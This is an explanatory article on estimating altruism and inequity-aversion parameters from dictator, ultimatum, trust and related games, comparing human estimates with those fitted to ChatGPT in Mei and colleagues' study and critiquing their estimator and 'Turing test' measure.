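# Altruism and inequity-aversion parameters fitted to chat models, compared with human data

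## What the parameters measure and what values people have

Altruism and inequity-aversion parameters are numbers that describe how much a person cares about other people's payoffs. Economists estimate them from choices in simple money games. They pick a utility function, a formula that scores each possible outcome, and find the parameter values that make it best predict the person's choices. Since 2023, researchers have given the same games to ChatGPT and later chat models, fitted the same formulas to the answers, and compared the results with human data.

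In the simplest of these games, a person makes one decision, which is how much of $100 to give to a stranger. Suppose she keeps $70 and gives $30. If she put a weight of 0.7 on her own payoff and 0.3 on the stranger's, she would lose 0.4 in utility on every dollar she gave, so she would do best to give nothing. Her gift of 30% therefore doesn't imply a weight of 0.3. That weight would mean she would give up a dollar only if the stranger gained more than 0.7/0.3, or about $2.33, so it is mostly a prediction about other choices, in which the stranger gains more or less than a dollar for each dollar she gives up. Explaining the $30 gift itself requires either a nonlinear utility function or some randomness in her choices.

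### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

The $100 decision is a dictator game, in which one player splits a sum of money and the other must accept the split. A player who wants only money keeps all of it. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews the experiments and reports that many people give something, and that the amounts cluster at zero and half. The share of people who choose each of these amounts varies considerably. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) compares two data sets. In one, about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, 60 percent gave something but less than half, and 20 percent gave half. In the other, the shares were roughly 40, 20 and 40 percent.

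In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Among 875 offers that Fehr and Schmidt collected from earlier experiments, 71 percent gave the responder between 40 and 50 percent of the money, and about 4 percent gave less than a fifth. Responders often rejected the low offers. If players wanted only money, responders would accept any positive amount, and proposers who expected this would offer next to nothing.

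A dictator who keeps more than half the money is ahead of the other player, so dictator choices give evidence of how people weigh another person's money when they have more. A responder who faces a low offer in the ultimatum game is behind, so rejections give evidence of how people weigh it when they have less. A proposer's offer is harder to interpret because it reflects both generosity and fear of rejection.

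### Four utility functions

Write *own* for the chooser's payoff and *other* for the other player's. The plainest formula is a weighted average:

U = b·own + (1 − b)·other

U is utility and b is the weight the chooser puts on her own payoff. At b = 1 she is selfish, at b = 0.5 she counts both payoffs equally, and at b = 0 she cares only about the other player.

Fehr and Schmidt built their formula on the gap between the two payoffs:

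U = own − α·max(other − own, 0) − β·max(own − other, 0)

The expression max(z, 0) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise, so at most one of the two penalties applies at a time. The envy parameter α is the utility the chooser loses for each dollar the other player is ahead, and the guilt parameter β is the utility she loses for each dollar she is ahead. "Envy" and "guilt" are nicknames, and the formula does not depend on what the chooser feels.

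Fehr and Schmidt require β to be at least 0 and below 1, because someone with β = 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead. They also require β to be no larger than α, because they assume people mind being behind more than being ahead. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up one dollar if doing so reduces the payoff of the player who is ahead by at least (1 + α)/α dollars, so she will pay a dollar to destroy $2 if α = 1, or to destroy $1.25 if α = 4.

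The third formula goes back to Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002). Leaving out its reciprocity term, which lowers the weight on a player who has behaved badly, it has two branches:

U = (1 − ρ)·own + ρ·other, when own is at least as large as other

U = (1 − σ)·own + σ·other, when own is smaller than other

In the Charness-Rabin model, ρ is the weight the chooser puts on the other player's payoff when she is ahead, and σ is the weight when she is behind. Neither has to be positive. Charness and Rabin wanted to allow for a willingness to help someone who is already better off, which the Fehr-Schmidt restrictions exclude. Their subjects cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest ones, than about reducing differences.

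Last comes CES utility, named for its constant elasticity of substitution:

U = [a·own^r + (1 − a)·other^r]^(1/r)

The parameter a is the weight on own payoff. The parameter r, which is at most 1, governs the trade-off between equality and total payoff. At r = 1 the formula is again the weighted average, so only the weighted total matters. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes own^a · other^(1−a). As r falls towards minus infinity, utility approaches the smaller of the two payoffs, so in the limit an extra dollar for the richer player adds nothing to utility. The economists James Andreoni and John Miller used this family of utility functions to sort people into selfish, equalising and total-maximising types.

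### One scale for the first three

The first three formulas are versions of one another. When the chooser is ahead, the Fehr-Schmidt formula is own − β·(own − other), which rearranges to (1 − β)·own + β·other, the upper Charness-Rabin branch with ρ = β. When she is behind, it is own − α·(other − own), or (1 + α)·own − α·other, the lower branch with σ = −α. Envy is thus a negative weight on the payoff of someone who is ahead. The weighted average is the case where the weight on the other's payoff is the same whether the chooser is ahead or behind, so ρ = σ = 1 − b.

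Any result stated in b, in α and β, or in ρ and σ can therefore be put on the same scale, as the weight the chooser gives the other player's payoff when ahead and the weight when behind. The table works through a 70/30 split of $100, and the same split with the roles reversed, using parameters chosen so that the models agree when the chooser is ahead.

| Utility function and parameter values | Weight on other when ahead | Weight on other when behind | Utility of own 70, other 30 | Utility of own 30, other 70 |
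|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, b = 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 58 | 42 |
| Fehr-Schmidt, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 58 | 10 |
| Charness-Rabin, ρ = 0.3, σ = −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 58 | 10 |
| CES, a = 0.7, r near 0 | varies with the split | varies with the split | 54.3 | 38.7 |
| CES, a = 0.7, r = −1 | varies with the split | varies with the split | 50 | 36.2 |

The Fehr-Schmidt entry for the 70/30 split, for instance, is 70 − 0.3·40 = 58, and the weighted average is also 0.7·70 + 0.3·30 = 58. As long as the dictator keeps at least half, an altruist with b = 0.7 and an inequity-averse person with β = 0.3 assign the same utility to every split, so no number of such choices can tell them apart. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, make the same point about any dictator game with a fixed total: every dollar that goes to the poorer player also narrows the gap, so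 the task confuses altruism with a dislike of inequality. The two people's utilities differ only when the other player is ahead. Offered $30 out of $100, the altruist gets a utility of 42 from accepting and 0 from rejecting. She never rejects an offer, and neither does anyone else whose utility is a weighted average with b between 0 and 1, because rejection requires a negative σ.

All three straight-line formulas share the defect of predicting that a person with β = 0.3 keeps all $100, because they value an equal split at 50, a 70/30 split at 58 and keeping everything at 70. In general, the Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts a gift of zero when β is below 0.5 and a gift of half when β is above it. At exactly 0.5, the dictator is indifferent among all gifts up to half. The weighted average does worse, since it predicts that a dictator with b below 0.5 gives everything away. Fehr and Schmidt concede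 that the dictator data clearly refute the all-or-half prediction. They address this by making the guilt penalty nonlinear, so that the first dollars of advantage count at a different rate from the last.

CES utility already includes curvature. With a = 0.7 and r near 0, the best split of $100 is 70/30, but the same split is also best with a = 0.60 and r = 0.5, or with a = 0.84 and r = −1. Because each r has some a that makes a $30 gift optimal, one observed gift cannot identify both parameters. The usual solution is the budget-set task, a dictator game in which the price of giving varies from round to round. When giving becomes cheaper, a chooser with r above 0 spends more of her budget on the other player and a chooser with r below 0 spends less, which makes it possible to estimate r separately from a. CES weights convert simply to the common scale only when the payoffs are equal, where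 the weight on the other player's payoff is 1 − a. At unequal payoffs, the weight depends on the split. In the first CES row of the table, it reaches 0.5 at 70/30, which is why that chooser stops giving at $30.

### From choices to parameters

A utility function ranks the options. It contains no account of how often a person takes the second-best one, and people do this constantly, choosing one way on Monday and another way on Tuesday from the same list. A fitted model therefore adds choice noise, the part that lets the chooser sometimes pick an option other than the one with the highest utility. The most common version is the softmax rule, also known as logit, which Stanley and colleagues use. For a choice between options A and B, the probability of A is

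P(A) = e^(U(A)/τ) / [e^(U(A)/τ) + e^(U(B)/τ)]

where the temperature τ sets the amount of noise. With more than two options, the denominator has one term for each. A τ near zero makes the better option almost certain, and a very large τ turns the choice into a coin toss. Take the person with β = 0.3, who gets a utility of 70 from keeping $100 and 50 from an equal split. With τ = 10 she keeps everything 88 percent of the time. With τ = 100 she does so 55 percent of the time. What matters is the size of the utility difference relative to τ, so small mistakes are common under this rule and expensive ones are rare.

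Maximum likelihood estimation finds the parameter values that make the person's choices most probable. For each set of values it tries, a computer multiplies together the probabilities of all the choices the person made. This product is the likelihood, and in practice the computer maximizes it by maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. Without noise in the model, every choice would have probability one or zero, so a single slip would make the likelihood zero. No parameter values would then fit a person who ever contradicted herself.

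Good experiments vary the payoffs because a single choice problem cannot identify both β and the noise term τ. Suppose someone chooses ten times between $100 for herself with nothing for the other player and $50 each, and takes the equal split seven times. In Fehr-Schmidt utility the equal split is better by 100β − 50, so the softmax probability matches the observed 70 percent when (100β − 50)/τ = 0.85. A β of 0.58 with τ = 10 roughly satisfies this, and so does a β of 0.75 with τ = 30. The choices therefore fit either a mild preference with little noise or a strong preference with a lot of it. Now suppose she also faces a second problem, where the alternative to the $100 is $40 each, and takes the equal split half the time. In the model she is then indifferent between the two options, which puts β at 0.6, and the first problem yields a τ of about 12.

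Perfectly consistent choices also make β hard to estimate. If a participant chooses $50 each all ten times, the likelihood keeps rising as β grows or τ shrinks, without reaching a peak. The data show only that β exceeds 0.5. Any more precise figure comes from the researcher's search limits or prior assumptions.

Noise can also look like generosity. Suppose the chooser with β = 0.3 and α = 0.5 can pick any of the 101 whole-dollar splits of the $100, and τ is 10. Her utility is highest when she gives nothing, but under the softmax rule she gives about $18 on average, because her possible errors are gifts above zero. An analyst who looked only at that average would wrongly attribute it to mild altruism. The opposite error is also possible, since a person who really prefers splits like 70/30 will appear in a straight-line model as selfish or equalising with a high temperature.

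### The distribution Fehr and Schmidt assumed

The most widely used human benchmark began as an assumption by Fehr and Schmidt. They chose a single, simple mixture of people that agreed with evidence from the ultimatum game, to see whether it could account for behaviour in several games.

Fehr and Schmidt inferred α from the offers that responders reject. A responder offered a share s of the money, with s below one half, gets s − α·(1 − 2s) from accepting and 0 from rejecting, so she accepts only if s is at least α/(1 + 2α). Some people in every experiment reject offers close to an equal split, and Fehr and Schmidt gave 10 percent of the population an α of 4, which makes their smallest acceptable offer 4/9. They gave another 30 percent an α of 1 (smallest acceptable offer 1/3), 30 percent an α of 0.5 (1/4), and the remaining 30 percent an α of 0.

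For β they worked back from offers. About 40 percent of proposers suggest an equal split, 30 percent offer between 40 and 50 percent, and 30 percent offer less than 40 percent. The corresponding values are 0.6, 0.25 and 0. Fehr and Schmidt list the shares for α and for β separately, but their own rule that β may not exceed α leaves only one way of pairing them:

| Share of people | Envy parameter α | Smallest share accepted | Guilt parameter β | Best offer as proposer |
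|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | any | 0 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 4/9 |
| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | 0.6 | 1/2 |

The averages are 0.85 for α and 0.315 for β. The β values of 0, 0.25 and 0.6 are less precise than their decimals suggest, because each stands for a wide interval. Even a wholly selfish proposer who faces this population should offer a third of the money, since 90 percent of responders accept it and the proposer can expect 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60 of the total. An offer of a quarter brings in only 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that every β below 0.235 leads to the same offer of a third, every β between 0.235 and 0.5 to the next offer up, and every β above 0.5 to an equal split.

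Fehr and Schmidt then checked the mixture against market games and public-goods games, where players decide how much to pay into a common pot, and found rough agreement in what they describe as a crude test. The mixture fits the dictator game badly because it implies that 60 percent of people give nothing, 40 percent give half and nobody gives an amount in between.

### What later experiments estimated

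*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) collects 289 estimates that researchers have since fitted to data, 145 of α and 144 of β, from 42 studies in 40 articles. Every study paid its subjects. Thirty-one used only college students, and four used samples representative of the Danish, Dutch or German public.

Nunnari and Pozzi weight the estimates by their precision and adjust for studies that contribute several estimates. They find a mean envy parameter α of 0.469 (95 percent confidence interval 0.298 to 0.639) and a mean guilt parameter β of 0.331 (0.269 to 0.393). The mean β is close to the value assumed in 1999, but the mean α is little more than half the value assumed then. On the common scale, the average person puts a weight of about 0.33 on the other player's money when ahead and about −0.47 when behind.

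The guilt estimate, β, implies that a person who is ahead would pay up to β/(1 − β), or $0.49, to raise the other player's payoff by a dollar. Nunnari and Pozzi report that a person who is behind would pay $0.87 to lower the other's payoff by a dollar, which they compute as α/(1 − α), but this formula does not follow from the utility function. Fehr and Schmidt derive that such a person would pay up to one dollar to lower the other's payoff by (1 + α)/α dollars. That is α/(1 + α) per dollar of reduction, or about $0.32 when α is 0.469. By this calculation, the average person would pay more to help the other player when ahead than to hurt them when behind.

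The estimates vary widely around these means. The raw estimates of α range from −0.46 to 4.50, with a median of only 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.65. Those of β range from −2.12 to 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Many of these published estimates are averages over a whole subject pool, so their spread does not measure how much individuals differ. Sampling error accounts for almost none of the variation. For α, about 58 percent of the variation is between studies and 42 percent is between estimates within the same study.

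Part of the variation comes from the choice of game. Nunnari and Pozzi separate strategic games, in which a player's earnings also depend on what others do, from individual choices such as the dictator game. Their regressions imply these averages:

| Kind of task | Envy parameter α | Guilt parameter β |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choices | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Strategic games | 0.83 | 0.23 |

The most likely reason for the gap in α is that responders who reject a low offer are also punishing the person who made it. The Fehr-Schmidt formula has no term for retaliation, so the fitted α includes it along with envy. Whatever the cause, there is no single human α to compare a chat model with. Comparing a model's α from dictator choices with a human α from ultimatum games introduces a difference of about 0.6, even if the model and the humans would behave alike in the same game. Estimates also vary by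 region, though less. Subjects in Southern Europe have an average β of 0.48, about 0.2 higher than subjects in Northern Europe or the United States.

The estimates also call two of the 1999 restrictions into question. α is zero or negative in 57 of the 145 cases, which means that the subjects put zero or, often, positive weight on the payoff of someone ahead of them. β is at least as large as α in 83 of the 140 pairs that include both parameters. Stanley and colleagues find the same reversal with a different design. They used a series of two-option dictator games and drew each player's payoffs at random from 1 to 5, so the other player was often ahead and the total was rarely constant. In the best of the 526 utility functions they compared, aversion to being ahead is stronger than aversion to being behind. Most people put a positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but they weight their own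 about nine times as heavily. Treated simply as a payoff weight, this would be b = 0.9, which seems much more selfish than the weight of one third in the meta-analysis. The two weights are hard to compare, because Stanley and colleagues' function has separate terms for altruism and guilt, while a Fehr-Schmidt fit has to express both through β.

Selective publication could have biased the averages. Nunnari and Pozzi find signs of asymmetry in the published estimates, and their correction lowers α to 0.34 and raises β to 0.40. This would remove the supposed excess of envy over guilt, though they do not find the evidence of bias compelling. An average may also describe few individuals. For example, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, sort their subjects into three stable types, none of them purely selfish.

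### A chat model as the chooser

When researchers put these games to a chat model, a prompt describes the $100 and the stranger, and the model returns a text answer such as "I would keep $50". Usually nobody receives any money, whereas every subject in the meta-analysis had real earnings at stake. The model draws each word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt in a fresh conversation can bring a different answer, and researchers typically repeat it tens or hundreds of times. Because all the answers come from one system under one prompt, their spread is closer to the inconsistency of a single person than to the differences among a hundred people. The spread also depends on a sampling temperature that the researcher can often set. This temperature is a different quantity from the τ of the softmax choice rule, although a fitted τ will absorb some of its effect. At a low temperature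 the answers may all be identical, and then the likelihood has no peak, as with the person who took the equal split ten times out of ten. Wording is a further difficulty, as it is with people. Capraro and colleagues cite an experiment in which responders turned down more offers when the option read "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it read "reducing the proposer's payoff", although the same money was at stake. A parameter fitted to a chat model thus describes how its answers vary with the payoffs under a particular prompt and sampling setting. The description can be accurate and can predict answers to new splits whether or not the model has any desires.

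## ChatGPT against 88,595 classroom players: the weight on a partner's payoff

In 2023 Mei, Xie and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT play games that tens of thousands of students had already played in class. Their paper, *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024), estimates that the chatbots act as if they maximize an even average of their own and their partner's payoffs, which is a payoff weight b of 0.5. The best-fitting b for the students was 0.6. Both numbers depend heavily on the games and the formula, as shown by the prompts, payoffs and error curves in the preprint, *A Turing Test* (2023).

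### The players and the prompts

The human data come from MobLab, an online platform that teachers use to run economics experiments in class. They cover 88,595 players in 59 countries from 2015 to 2023. Most were college or high school students, and well over half the sessions were in the United States. Few played for money, though some instructors tied grades to the results.

The chatbots were frozen versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from March 2023. Mei and colleagues kept the default sampling temperature of 1 and the default system prompt, which tells the model it is a helpful assistant. They described each game in a fresh conversation and asked for one concrete choice, normally 30 times per role. The money was hypothetical. They threw out unusable answers, which made up 1.3 percent of GPT-4's answers and 12.7 percent of GPT-3.5's in the dictator, ultimatum and trust games.

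Besides the dictator and ultimatum games, three games involved a partner:

- In the trust game, an investor with $100 sends any part of it to a banker. The amount triples on the way, and the banker decides how much to return.
- In the public-goods game, four players with $20 each decide how much to pay into a pot, and every player then receives half of the pot's total.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn $400 each if both cooperate and $300 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $700 and the other player nothing.

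A further game, in which players open boxes that may hide a bomb, measures attitudes to risk and involves no partner.

### Gifts and earnings

In the dictator game, the students gave $25.68 of the $100 on average. GPT-4 gave exactly $50 every time. GPT-3.5 gave between $20 and $80, most often $30, and averaged $35.17. Many students gave nothing, which neither chatbot ever did.

For the other games, Mei and colleagues calculated what each player would earn on average against a randomly drawn student. Each cell below gives the player's payoff and then the partner's, in dollars.

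| Game and role | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 74.14 / 25.68 | 50.00 / 50.00 | 64.83 / 35.17 |
| Ultimatum, proposer | 33.51 / 35.19 | 45.98 / 45.98 | 35.10 / 32.79 |
| Ultimatum, responder | 35.19 / 33.51 | 37.60 / 39.60 | 38.26 / 36.75 |
| Trust, investor | 111.33 / 76.03 | 108.01 / 84.13 | 104.63 / 68.04 |
| Trust, banker (after a $50 investment) | 90.79 / 109.21 | 60.83 / 139.17 | 37.50 / 162.50 |
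| Public goods (gain over the $20) | 9.04 / 9.04 | 8.39 / 9.69 | 7.97 / 10.10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, first round | 345.12 / 345.12 | 205.48 / 531.31 | 250.48 / 471.31 |

GPT-4's partners earn more than the students' partners in all seven roles, while GPT-4 itself earns more than a student only in the ultimatum game. The partners' advantage is largest in the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-4 cooperated in 92 percent of first rounds and the students in 45 percent, so GPT-4 would often cooperate with someone who defects. GPT-3.5's partners earn less than the students' partners when it proposes a split or invests, but much more when it is the banker.

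These payoffs are evidence that GPT-4 was more generous than the average student under this prompt. A utility function is needed only to express the difference as a value of b.

### How the estimator works

The main method measures how much utility a player's choices would lose if the player really had a given b. Mei and colleagues first calculate the expected payoffs to the player and the partner for every possible action, assuming the partner behaves like a random student. For example, 92 percent of students accept a $50 offer in the ultimatum game, so the expected payoff from that offer is $45.98 for each side.

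They then combine the two expected payoffs in the weighted average, once for each b from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each b, some action yields the highest utility. The error of a chosen action is its proportional shortfall from that maximum, squared:

error = (1 − U of the chosen action / U of the best action)²

Averaging this over all the player's choices gives an error for each game, and averaging those errors over games gives one error curve. The estimate is the b where the curve is lowest.

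In the dictator game, for example, if b = 0.6, keeping everything gives the highest utility, 60. GPT-4's equal split gives 50, which falls short by one sixth, so the squared error is 0.028. If b = 1, the highest utility is 100, so the equal split falls short by half and the squared error is 0.25.

Averaged across games, GPT-4's squared error is 0.05 at b = 0.4, 0.03 at both 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.06 at 0.7. GPT-3.5's is 0.05 at both 0.5 and 0.6, and the students' is 0.05 at 0.5 and 0.04 at 0.6. The headline difference in b between people and chatbots therefore depends on error differences of 0.01 or less. The grid of b values is also too coarse to distinguish 0.52 from 0.58, and Mei and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the best-fitting values.

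### The flat spot at b = 0.5

At b = 0.5, the weighted average is half of the combined payoff. In a dictator game the combined payoff is always $100, so every split has a utility of 50 and is a best response. The error is therefore zero for GPT-4, which always gives half, and for the students, who give about a quarter on average. It would also be zero for someone who gave nothing or chose the amount at random. Mei and colleagues recognize that the formula ignores how a total is allocated when b = 0.5, but the consequence for the estimate is severe, because a game with a fixed total can never provide evidence against b = 0.5.

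The banker's role in the trust game has the same property, because the investment has already tripled and the banker only divides it. The public-goods game has it too, because the formula counts only one partner's payoff. Each dollar a player contributes costs that player 50 cents and pays each of the other three 50 cents, so the combined payoff of the player and one partner doesn't change. If the formula counted all three partners, a player with b = 0.5 would contribute the whole $20, because giving up 50 cents would bring the others $1.50. The payoffs in the table imply that GPT-4 contributed about $10.30 on average and the students about $9. Both averages fit b = 0.5 perfectly when the formula counts one partner.

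In the prisoner's dilemma the error at b = 0.5 is also 0.01 or less for all three players, so only the two ultimatum roles and the trust investor can distinguish people from chatbots. Moving from b = 0.5 to b = 0.6 improves the students' fit most in the ultimatum proposer's role, where their error falls from 0.18 to 0.14. Because proposers also fear rejection, the students' 0.6 can't be attributed only to a stronger preference for their own money.

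### What curvature adds

CES utility with r = 1/2 removes the flat spot because a further dollar is worth less to a player who already has more. The formula becomes

U = [b·√own + (1 − b)·√other]²

Suppose the dictator divides $100. The best split is the one at which moving a dollar from one player to the other no longer raises the sum in brackets. The last dollar the dictator keeps adds b/(2√own) to that sum, and the last dollar the other player receives adds (1 − b)/(2√other). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives √own/√other = b/(1 − b), and therefore

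own/other = (b/(1 − b))²

With b = 0.5, the ratio is 1 and the only best response is an equal split. With b = 0.6, the ratio is 2.25 and the best response is a gift of about $31, so different gifts now imply different weights.

Mei and colleagues fitted this formula with the error method and also with a logit (the softmax rule). The dictator results are:

| Dictator game | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
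|---|---|---|---|
| Average gift | $25.68 | $50.00 | $35.17 |
| b with the lowest error, r = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b from the logit, r = 1 | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.509 |
| b with the lowest error, r = 1/2 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 (tied) | 0.5 to 0.6 (tied) |
| b from the logit, r = 1/2 | 0.658 | 0.500 | 0.582 |
| Best gift implied by the last estimate | $21.27 | $50.00 | $34.03 |

The same student choices thus give a b between 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the method. The curved formula puts the three players in the right order, and the gifts it implies come close to the averages. They needn't match exactly, because the logit allows for errors and a single optimum describes students poorly when many give nothing and many give half.

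The value r = 1/2 is an assumption. For other values of r below 1, the exponent 2 in the ratio becomes 1/(1 − r). Ignoring noise, a gift of $25.68 then corresponds to b = 0.63 when r = 1/2, 0.74 when r is near 0, and 0.89 when r = −1. GPT-4's equal split gives b = 0.5 for every r. The dictator data therefore support an even weighting for GPT-4 within this family of curved formulas, but the gap between GPT-4 and the students depends on r, and is 0.13 when r = 1/2 and 0.39 when r = −1. A Fehr-Schmidt dictator with a guilt parameter β above 0.5 would also give exactly half, so GPT-4's gifts are equally good evidence of an aversion to being ahead.

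### A logit with no free noise parameter

Mei and colleagues leave the temperature τ out of the softmax rule, which fixes it at 1 in the units of the game. A utility difference of one dollar then has the same effect on the odds of choosing one option over another, whether the stakes are $20 or $700 and whether the chooser is erratic or perfectly consistent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player $300 and brings the partner $400, whatever the partner chooses. The utility of cooperating exceeds that of defecting by 400(1 − b) − 300b, or 400 − 700b, so a player is indifferent at b = 4/7, about 0.571. With τ = 1, a utility difference of a few dollars makes cooperation nearly certain or nearly impossible, so the estimate of b must be extremely close to 4/7 to allow for a mix of cooperation and defection.

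The students cooperated 45 percent of the time, so the logit requires 400 − 700b = −0.20, which gives b = 0.572. GPT-4 cooperated 92 percent of the time, so the logit requires 400 − 700b = 2.40, which gives b = 0.568. A 47-point gap in cooperation therefore produces a difference of only 0.004 in b. If τ were 100 instead, the same cooperation rates would imply a b of 0.60 for the students and 0.23 for GPT-4. If the payoffs were in cents and τ stayed at 1, both estimates would round to 0.571.

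GPT-4's published confidence interval in this game runs from 0.567 to 0.569 and excludes the students' value. This is good evidence that GPT-4 cooperated more often than the students. But the narrow interval doesn't show how precisely the data identify b, because the calculation treats the noise level as known.

In the dictator game with r = 1, the logit makes the probability of each gift depend on (1 − 2b)/τ, so the data can identify only this ratio. The students' b of 0.517 with τ = 1 fits exactly as well as 0.67 with τ = 10. Estimating the noise parameter τ along with b would not help, because a single task with a fixed total cannot identify both. Separating them would require varying the price of giving or fitting several games with the same b and τ.

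GPT-4's estimate also looks odd because all splits have equal utility at b = 0.5 and r = 1. The fitted logit therefore gives each of the 101 whole-dollar gifts the same probability, about 1 percent, even though GPT-4 made the same choice every time. The curved formula raises the probability of that choice to about 4 percent but still predicts many gifts of $40 and $60. Both versions recover the right average gift, but neither reproduces GPT-4's consistency. A free noise parameter in the curved version would have shrunk towards zero and captured it.

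### Why the ultimatum game yields b = 1

The ultimatum game is the exception to the values near one half. Mei and colleagues report a best fit of b = 1 there, meaning pure selfishness, and the logit estimate with r = 1 is 1.000 in both roles for the students and both chatbots. These estimates are at the upper limit of the permitted range, and GPT-4's confidence interval as proposer, 0.851 to 1.149, extends beyond it.

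GPT-4 offered $50 in every session as proposer, the same amount it gave as dictator. Because students often reject low offers, $50 is also close to the best choice for a selfish proposer. GPT-4's error is 0.01 at b = 0.5 and rounds to zero at every grid value from 0.6 to 1, so the error method barely distinguishes a fair proposer from a selfish one who expects low offers to be rejected.

The logit fits best at b = 1 largely because GPT-4 never offered far more than half under the default prompt, and selfishness has little to do with it. At b = 0.5, utility depends only on the combined payoff, which is $100 if the responder accepts. A responder is at least as likely to accept $90 as $50, so the formula predicts offers far above half at least as often as equal ones. A high b fits better because it lowers the proposer's utility from overly generous offers.

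The formula explains the responder's choices even less well. GPT-4's answers for the smallest offer it would accept cluster at $1 and $50. In these models only envy can justify a refusal, so an answer of $50 is a mistake at every b between 0 and 1. The mistake is a smaller loss for a selfish player, because rejecting $20 out of $100 destroys $20 if only her own payoff counts and $80 if only her partner's does. The error curve therefore falls all the way to b = 1, from 0.17 to 0.06 for GPT-4 and from 0.23 to 0.09 for the students.

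### Does GPT-4 maximize the combined payoff?

Mei and colleagues interpret b = 0.5 as maximizing the total payoff of both players. The trust investor's role tests this interpretation because the investor's choice changes the total. Every dollar invested becomes three, so an investor maximizing the total would invest all $100, raising the total from $100 to $300. GPT-4 invested about $46 on average and, under the default prompt, apparently never more than $50. Investing $50 brings the total to $200, a third below the maximum. Of all the roles GPT-4 played, b = 0.5 fits its behavior worst in this one, with an error of 0.13.

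GPT-4's play in the public-goods game is also hard to reconcile with concern for the total payoff. Each dollar contributed returns two dollars to the group of four, yet GPT-4 usually contributed about half of what it had. As a responder in the ultimatum game, it often demanded at least $50, which risks losing the whole $100 for both players. Only its frequent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and its preference for equal ultimatum offers fit easily with concern for the total, and a player who cared about equality or its own payoff would also make equal offers.

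A simpler rule, that GPT-4 tends to answer with half of whatever it has, fits many of these choices at least as well. It matches GPT-4's $50 gift, its $50 offer, and its most common investment ($50) and contribution ($10). Mei and colleagues didn't test this rule against the utility functions. A test would require games in which the halfway answer, the equal outcome and the largest total are three different choices.

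The fitted b, the weight on a player's own payoff, also differs between roles. For the banker, the curved logit gives 0.475 for the students, 0.395 for GPT-4 and 0.300 for GPT-3.5. The students' b was 0.658 as dictator, and GPT-3.5 was less generous than GPT-4 as dictator but more generous as banker. The most natural explanation is that a banker is repaying someone who took a risk. Without a separate term for reciprocity, b includes the effect of that motive, so the dictator's b would predict the banker's choices badly.

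### Sensitivity to the prompt

When Mei and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to explain its choice as dictator, its average gift rose from $35.20 to $46.20. That $11 increase is larger than the $9.50 gap between GPT-3.5 and the average student. When the prompt mentioned a game host who hands over the $100, the average gift was $41.70. GPT-3.5 also gave more when told to act as a public relations specialist, a journalist or an investment fund manager, and less as a mathematician. GPT-4 continued to split the money equally as dictator under all these changes, so its weight on the partner's payoff as dictator is more stable than GPT-3.5's. Its choices outside the dictator role varied more, and as a mathematician it mostly accepted offers as low as $1.

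Different versions of ChatGPT can behave differently. The paid web version, which Mei and colleagues describe as close to GPT-4, invested only $19.60 on average in the trust game. Matthew Jackson, one of the four researchers, cautioned in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Study finds ChatGPT’s latest bot behaves like humans, only better* that it was unclear how stable the behaviours would be or how the chatbots would act in other situations.

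### What the Turing test rewards

The study's title refers to a comparison that does not use b. For each game, Mei and colleagues draw 10,000 random pairs of actions, one from the chatbot's answers and one from the students'. The player whose action is more common among students wins the round, and equally common actions tie. As a baseline, they match students with students, which yields 39.5 percent wins, 39.5 percent losses and the rest ties.

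GPT-4 won 45.2 percent of rounds on average and lost 31.3 percent, so it did better than a student. GPT-3.5 won 30.0 percent and lost 45.3 percent. Mei and colleagues conclude from this that GPT-4 passes the Turing test and GPT-3.5 fails. In their procedure, a frequency count decides each round, and nobody tries to tell the players apart. This differs a good deal from the test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), where more recent systems conversed with a human judge.

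A model can beat the students on this count by choosing common actions. As ultimatum proposer, GPT-4 offered $50 every time, which is also the students' most common offer, so it won 66 percent of rounds, tied 34 percent and lost none. A student drawn at random loses about 40 percent of rounds, because many students make less common offers. A machine that always chose the most common human action would never lose a round in any game, even though its behaviour would show none of the variation found in a human population.

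Winning also doesn't require fairness. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 won only 4 percent of rounds and lost 50 percent, because it usually cooperated and 55 percent of students defected. A chatbot that always defected would have won 45 percent of rounds and lost none. In the dictator game, GPT-4 passed comfortably by giving $50, though its average gift was almost twice the students'.

Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a judge who knew both the chatbot's and the students' distributions of actions could weigh how likely each action was to come from the chatbot. Such a judge would pick out a machine that always played the students' most common move. They preferred their version of the test because Turing's judge has no prior knowledge of the machine. They also note that a mismatch between the two distributions does not by itself show whether the chatbot resembles a person,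 because all of its answers come from one system.

Later studies have reused the Turing test and the student data. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) applies both to newer models from several developers. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, added a measure of the distance between whole distributions. None of the chatbots they tested came close to the students by this measure, including those that passed the Turing test.

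## GPT-3.5 on budget-set tasks against 347 Americans

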